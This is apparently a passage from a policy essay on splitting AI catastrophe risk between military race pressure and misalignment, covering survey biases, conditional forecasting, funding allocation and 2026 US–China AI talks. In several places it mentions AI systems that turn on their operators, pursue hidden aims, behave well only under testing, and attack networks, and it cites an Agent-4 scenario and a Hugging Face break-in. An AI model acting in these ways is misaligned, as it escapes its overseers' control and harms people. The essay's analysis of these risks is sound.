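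Later experiments have mostly confirmed these effects. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't fully allow for missing branches. Asking for a range doesn't remove the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same dependence on the list when people gave lower and upper probabilities. Experience in the field offers limited protection. In a study of 32 men who had planned searches for missing people, some first considered five ways a person could have left the search area, while others first broke down the possibility that the person was still inside. The first group thought it more likely that the person had left.

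Why this effect occurs is less settled than whether it occurs. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested whether people forget the missing causes, are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the list to be complete. Each explanation would call for a different change to an AI survey, such as adding examples, clarifying definitions or warning about omissions. None of these experiments concerned AI risk, so the size of the effect on estimates of AI risk is unknown.

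Giving war its own line may raise its share by reminding a misalignment researcher of a danger they had neglected, in which case the longer list produces the better estimate. The car experiments can't show which list is more accurate, because they compared people's answers with each other and not with records of real breakdowns.

Organisers can still measure the effect by randomly giving half the respondents a list with a separate line for war and the other half a list in which war falls under "something else". If the list made no difference, the new line would take its share entirely from "something else", so any fall in misalignment's share would come from the list. Asking how many of 1,000 histories end in each way may also help, because Tversky and Koehler found a weaker effect for frequencies than for probabilities.

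The six questions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Each has two outcomes, so an even split is 50%. Someone who believes 15% and 5% but gives that split a weight of 0.1 would answer 18.5% and 9.5%. The total risk would look too high, and urgency would seem to roughly double the danger from misalignment instead of tripling it. Earlier answers can also influence later ones. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) offers a model for estimating and correcting both biases in online surveys.

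### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has already used conditional questions to study AI risk. Its study used a conditional tree, in which each event makes a final outcome more or less likely. The final outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and asked which events would greatly change their estimate of that outcome. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these judgments, and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter set. In the main survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, and 11 experts answered three or six each.

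The researchers ranked questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. A question scores low if it is about an event that would change the estimate greatly but will almost certainly never happen. A question about military urgency would score well in the invented example, because the chance of catastrophe is 21.7% with it and 5% without it.

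Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites (*p* = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. None of the top five questions concerned war or a military race, so the study doesn't supply the missing estimate.

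Respondents learned the basic method in about ten minutes, but many hesitated to give an exact probability of extinction. The survey software checked their answers for contradictions and asked them to revise any it found. For example, if someone gave an event a 30% chance and put the risk after that event at 40%, those answers alone implied a 12% risk, so their total could not be 10%. The researchers followed up if a contradiction remained.

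Combinations of events were harder because four events, each of which may or may not occur, can combine in 16 ways. McCaslin and colleagues asked only the superforecasters to work through them. A survey with military urgency as its only condition would be much easier, but a second condition, such as very fast AI progress, would double the number of situations to consider.

Anyone can now answer some of the institute's questions online. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes the extinction question, four indicators and four conditional pairs. In each pair, forecasters give one forecast if an indicator event happens and another if it doesn't. An organiser could build a similar pair with military urgency as the condition. *Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions* describes a version with dates as possible outcomes. That would suit catastrophes that urgency only hastens,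 because forecasters could show how much sooner they expect one.

Conditional answers also help locate a disagreement. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes comparing people's views by asking how different events would change their forecast of the same outcome. If a security analyst and a misalignment researcher assign war different shares of the risk, their six answers would show whether they disagree about the chance of urgency or about its effects.

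### Correlation, cause and confidence

A world with military urgency differs from a peaceful one in other ways, so urgency doesn't necessarily cause the difference between forecasts conditional on each. McCaslin and colleagues didn't limit their trees to causal links. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to a forecasting tool, distinguishes forecasts of what happens if the world turns out a certain way from causal forecasts of what happens if someone makes a particular choice.

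The sixth question lets respondents make this distinction. In the example, a respondent who answers 67% assumes that the histories with urgency would otherwise have been like the peaceful ones. One who answers 47% thinks that some other difference, such as faster AI progress, would have made the histories with urgency more dangerous anyway. The survey should ask respondents the reason for their answer.

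Timing can also distort the comparison. A catastrophe in 2030 would prevent urgency from beginning in 2035, so some histories count as peaceful only because disaster came early. Asking about several shorter periods would reduce this error.

Careful wording won't make respondents confident, and most respondents to the 2020 survey weren't. The ranges people give are also often too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value falls outside it 20–50% of the time. In one study they cite, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges did.

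The choice of respondents also affects the estimates. Of the 21 experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed, 13 put the chance of extinction from AI above 10%, while the median expert in the institute's earlier tournament put it at 3%. An average from either group could look precise but depend mostly on whom the organisers invited.

### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes war's share of AI risk should include the following:

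1. Definition: the outcome, and what counts as AI risk, misalignment and military urgency.
2. Period: the start and end dates, with a second end date if urgency may only hasten the catastrophe.
3. Rule: the one behind the main figure, and the reason for choosing it.
4. Joint cases: a separate figure for catastrophes that needed both causes. In the invented example, war alone accounts for 2 percentage points of risk, misalignment alone for 5, and the two together for 3.
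5. Range across rules: the lowest and highest shares that the same answers produce, which are 20% and 65% for war in the example.
6. Questions and answers: the exact wording, the list of categories that respondents saw, and the spread of individual answers as well as the average.

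## Use the shares to set priorities

If war accounts for somewhere between 20% and 65% of AI risk, the obvious way for a funder to use that estimate is to spend in proportion to it. Ord recommends roughly this in *The Precipice* and calls it the Principle of Proportionality. It applies when several risks are equally tractable, meaning that the same effort would reduce each by the same fraction, or when nobody knows which is more tractable. The world should then ideally divide its resources among the risks in proportion to how much each contributes to total risk. A single funder should push the world's spending towards that ideal, so it also needs to know what everyone else spends.

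### Spending in proportion to risk

Critics have objected that Ord asserts this principle without proving it. Ord credits the point to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who only conjectures something close to it in his essay on the returns to research. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people who know how much good it would do to solve each problem, but not how hard each one is, should work on all the problems at once, with resources in proportion to the benefits. He adds that he saw no easy way to analyse the question.

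His main argument does supply most of a proof, though. He thinks many fields have logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of resources brings the same benefit. He expects this where problems vary enormously in difficulty, harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and no single discovery is worth far more than the others. Suppose a source carries risk *r* and already receives *x* dollars. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, the benefit of the next dollar is proportional to *r*/*x*. A funder can do better by moving money from a source with a low *r*/*x* to one with a high *r*/*x* until the ratios are equal, which makes spending proportional to risk.

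The result changes if returns follow a different curve. According to *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the foundation Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used a flatter curve for the charity evaluator GiveWell. On that curve, the benefit of the next dollar is proportional to *r*/*x*^0.375, and the best spending is proportional to about *r*^2.7. In the example with 1,000 histories, the last-link shares are 20% for war and 80% for misalignment. With those shares, the best spending on misalignment would be 4 times the spending on war if returns are logarithmic, and about 40 times on the flatter curve. Nobody has measured the curve for either alignment research or arms control.

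The sorting rule also affects how a funder would divide a budget. With $100 million, a funder would spend $20 million on war under the last-link shares and $65 million under the first-link shares. Ord's principle gives no reason to prefer either rule.

The derivation assumes that money spent on one source doesn't change the value of money spent on the other, which is false for catastrophes that need both causes. The example has 30 of these. Suppose that ending military urgency would cost $2 billion, ending misalignment would cost $4 billion, and partial spending brings a proportional reduction. The equal-split share gives each source half of these cases, so a funder with $2 billion might spend $1 billion on each. That would halve urgency and cut misalignment by a quarter, leaving 30 × ½ × ¾, or about 11 catastrophes. Spending the whole $2 billion on urgency would prevent all 30, because removing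 either cause is enough. The better target is therefore whichever cause is cheaper to reduce, though dividing the money could still be best if the first steps against each cause were much cheaper than the later ones.

### What the next dollar prevents

Almost no funder can end military urgency or misalignment, so comparing small reductions is more useful. If urgency became a tenth less common in the example, 30 of the 300 histories with urgency would become peaceful. Those 30 histories would average 6.5 catastrophes with urgency and 1.5 without it, so the change would prevent 5 of the 100 catastrophes. Cutting misalignment catastrophes by a tenth would prevent 8 of the 80.

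| Reduction | Urgency only | Misalignment only | Both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5 | 8 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| One half | 25 | 40 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| Complete | 50 | 80 | 100 | 30 |

The overlap is the number of catastrophes that we would count twice if we added the first two columns. It is tiny for small reductions, so funders can almost ignore it when they compare modest projects. It becomes serious when someone adds the benefits of complete peace to those of completely solving misalignment.

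If cutting misalignment by a tenth costs the same as cutting urgency by a tenth, the funder should choose to cut misalignment. The funder should choose urgency if the cut in misalignment costs more than 1.6 times (8/5) as much. Someone who used the last-link shares would switch to urgency only above 4 times (80/20). At a cost ratio of 3, that person would still choose alignment research, although the same money spent on reducing urgency would prevent nearly twice as many catastrophes. Someone who used the first-link shares would make the opposite mistake and choose to reduce urgency even if the two cuts cost the same.

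The gap between 5 and 8 is a factor of 1.6, which is small compared with the likely differences in what it costs to make progress on each problem. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines tractability as the percentage of a problem solved by a given percentage increase in resources. It takes as its baseline a problem for which doubling the resources would solve 10%, and argues that most problems under serious consideration are within a factor of ten of this in either direction. A problem ten times harder would need about 1,000 times the resources for the same progress, while one ten times easier would be almost completely solved by a single doubling.

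Neglectedness alone can make the source with the smaller share the higher priority. As an invented example, suppose the world spends $200 million a year on alignment research and $50 million on reducing military urgency, and that doubling either budget would prevent a tenth of the catastrophes in that source's share. A funder with another $50 million would prevent 5 catastrophes by spending it on reducing urgency, but only about 2 by spending it on alignment, even though misalignment has the larger share.

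However, logarithmic returns are a poor guide when we know something about how a problem works. One commenter on the post says that raising spending on a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither amount could pay for distributing doses to billions of people. Another looked into adapting to extreme heat and found no organisation to fund. Arms control may have both difficulties, because grants can't secure a treaty that a president doesn't want.

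A president's wishes can also change quickly. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who found the incoming Trump team uninterested in continuing talks with China about AI. By May 2026 the White House wanted an emergency channel, because Anthropic's model Mythos had alarmed officials in both countries. A project to prepare such a channel would have looked hopeless in 2025 and easy a year later, even if war's share of AI risk had not changed.

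### Who deserves the credit

An alignment researcher can argue that cases A and B could not happen without misalignment, so alignment work deserves the credit for preventing them. War cannot make a command system with the right aims turn on its operators. Alignment would protect people both in histories without a war and in those where diplomacy fails. In the version of the example that runs to 2100, misalignment's removal share is 94% and war's is 9%, because peace mostly postpones catastrophes caused by misaligned systems.

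This is a good reason to value alignment work, but not to give it all the credit, because military urgency is just as necessary as misalignment in the joint cases. Alignment also doesn't address case D, where the weapons already do what their operators want.

A security analyst can reply that competition would defeat existing alignment work. In *AI 2027*, monitoring had found warning signs about Agent-4, and the committee kept using it anyway. Suppose researchers invent a slow training method that halves the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, and developers use it in all 700 peaceful histories but in only a third of the 300 with urgency. It then prevents 25 catastrophes, instead of the 40 it would prevent if developers used it in every history. Ending the urgency would prevent 50 of the 75 that remain. If developers had used the method everywhere despite the urgency, ending the urgency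 would prevent only 35 more. Part of the value of peace is therefore that it lets developers use the safety methods they already have.

The security analyst's argument is strongest for methods that slow developers down. Developers in a race would probably keep using a method that took no extra time and didn't reduce performance. Alignment researchers could therefore respond to competition by making their methods faster and reducing their effect on performance. Developers may not use good methods even when they aren't at war, as when OpenAI left its monitoring system off during the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

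Credit also affects which careers people choose. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that effective altruists concerned about existential risk tend to see someone who works on asteroids as tackling the real issue. They may see someone trying to ease tensions between the United States and China as an outsider, although Ord thinks great-power war contributes far more risk than asteroids. If young researchers want recognition from that community, too few may go into diplomacy.

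A funder who compares specific projects can ignore whether the 30 joint catastrophes are counted under war or misalignment. Moving them from war to misalignment makes misalignment a bigger problem, but it doesn't change how many catastrophes a particular treaty or training method would prevent. The comments on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* contain a general version of this argument. If people redefine a problem to make it larger, any given project solves a smaller percentage of it, and the two changes cancel out.

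Large organisations usually can't, because they use labels to assign work. Suppose the army in case B buys its command system from a commercial laboratory. The defence ministry records the danger as misalignment and expects the laboratory to deal with it. The laboratory records it as a risk of wartime use and expects the ministry to deal with it, since only the ministry knows how soldiers will use the system. Each list of risks is sensible, but nobody runs the missing test. Recording the case as joint and naming an official on each side who can stop the deployment would make someone responsible for the test.

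American policy towards China in November 2026 shows how a label can affect what governments restrict. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. Bessent insists in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that this understanding has "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead. The understanding covers Case B if its command system can launch a major operation by itself. It seems not to cover Case A, because the committee's decision to keep Agent-4 doing AI research was part of the race, even though the same rivalry drives both cases.

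### Conditions that can claim almost everything

An awkward objection to removal shares is that society's neglect of catastrophic risk is also a condition that could be removed. If governments and voters took such risks seriously enough, they would fund alignment research, insist on testing and restrain their armies, and perhaps 90 of the 100 catastrophes would not happen. Neglect would then be a larger risk factor than either war or misalignment. An analyst could make a similar case for short-sightedness or distrust.

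A large removal share doesn't make a condition a good target, even though the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a $10 million campaign would reduce neglect by one part in 10,000, while the same money spent on military hotlines and inspections would reduce urgency by one part in 1,000. The campaign would prevent 0.009 of the 100 catastrophes, and the hotlines and inspections would prevent 0.05, more than five times as many. Neglect also leads to catastrophe through more specific problems, such as an unfunded research programme or a cancelled test, and an analyst can usually estimate the benefit of fixing one of those with more confidence.

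The same objection applies to war. "End rivalry between great powers" is hardly more actionable than "make society care", so a 50% removal share for military urgency justifies looking for specific initiatives that would change what armies and laboratories deploy, but it doesn't justify every peace initiative. An analyst who can't say who would act and what they would do differently should leave the condition out of a list of priorities, however large its share.

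Ord saw the danger when he introduced the idea of risk factors. He values the idea because it lets people directly compare a risk with a condition that worsens other risks, and he worries that without it they focus too narrowly on separate threats. But in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he called it a "dangerous observation". Better education might lower existential risk, for example, and people who accepted that argument could drift into general good works that already have many supporters, making their effort too diffuse. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that people might also persuade themselves that whatever they already enjoyed working on was an important risk factor.

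### Measures that act on both causes

Some measures, most clearly a testing requirement that holds in wartime, break the connection between the two causes without ending rivalry or solving alignment. In the 1,000 histories, suppose such a requirement cut the misalignment rate from 15% to 5% in a tenth of the histories with urgency. It would prevent 3 catastrophes. Removing the urgency from those histories would prevent 5, because it would also stop 2 deliberate attacks with AI weapons. The testing requirement would therefore bring three-fifths of the benefit without requiring peace. It would bring less if misaligned systems had learned to behave well in tests.

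In the United States, a requirement of this kind would be safer in a statute. The board that Hegseth's January 2026 memo created can waive the Pentagon's own rules but not duties set by Congress. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills, on human responsibility in defence systems and on service members' readiness for AI. They aim to preserve human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI, and to protect the skills of the people who use it. Neither had passed by 22 November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI. More autonomous systems would make wartime testing more valuable and probably harder to enforce.

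Agreements between rivals can address both causes if they make each side less afraid and each side's systems less dangerous. In September 2026, the White House announced a US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The channel is most useful for case C. If a misaligned system attacked a foreign network, the system's owners could tell the other government that they hadn't ordered the attack. The channel might also help in case A by giving each side evidence that the other is struggling to control its systems.

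Before the channel can do this, each government first needs a way to make its own companies report serious incidents, the policy analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments then have to agree on what is serious enough to pass on. The Hugging Face break-in shows why the first step matters, since OpenAI took more than a week to detect the suspicious activity, and no government can report an incident it hasn't heard about. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high if both sides can protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful about going further. He thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now.

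An exchange of testing methods would address misalignment more directly. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models "before their release", as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* also lists shared testing practices among the aims of the talks. Better tests would help both countries find faulty systems, and an army that knew its rival was testing properly might feel less pressure to skip its own tests. The second benefit depends on trust, because sharing a method doesn't prove that either country uses it.

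The understanding about human involvement was still informal in late November. It didn't appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they still had to decide which operations count as major. The November 2024 accord, in which the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, is a precedent. It covers a much narrower set of decisions, so it is easier to tell what it forbids.

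Even a clear rule about human involvement might not prevent case B. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. An officer who has seconds to approve a strike may not have time to notice that the system is pursuing its own aims, even though the officer is involved in the decision. Wartime testing and human approval work better together, because the tests give the officer some reason to trust or distrust the recommendation.

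Other measures may reduce one cause but worsen the other. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. A larger American lead could give American developers more time for safety work. But Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals to limit a capability as a trap, and chip restrictions could deepen that suspicion. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where every team knows every team's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. If restrictions raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.25 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, that level would fall from 0.4 to 0.33, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 67%.
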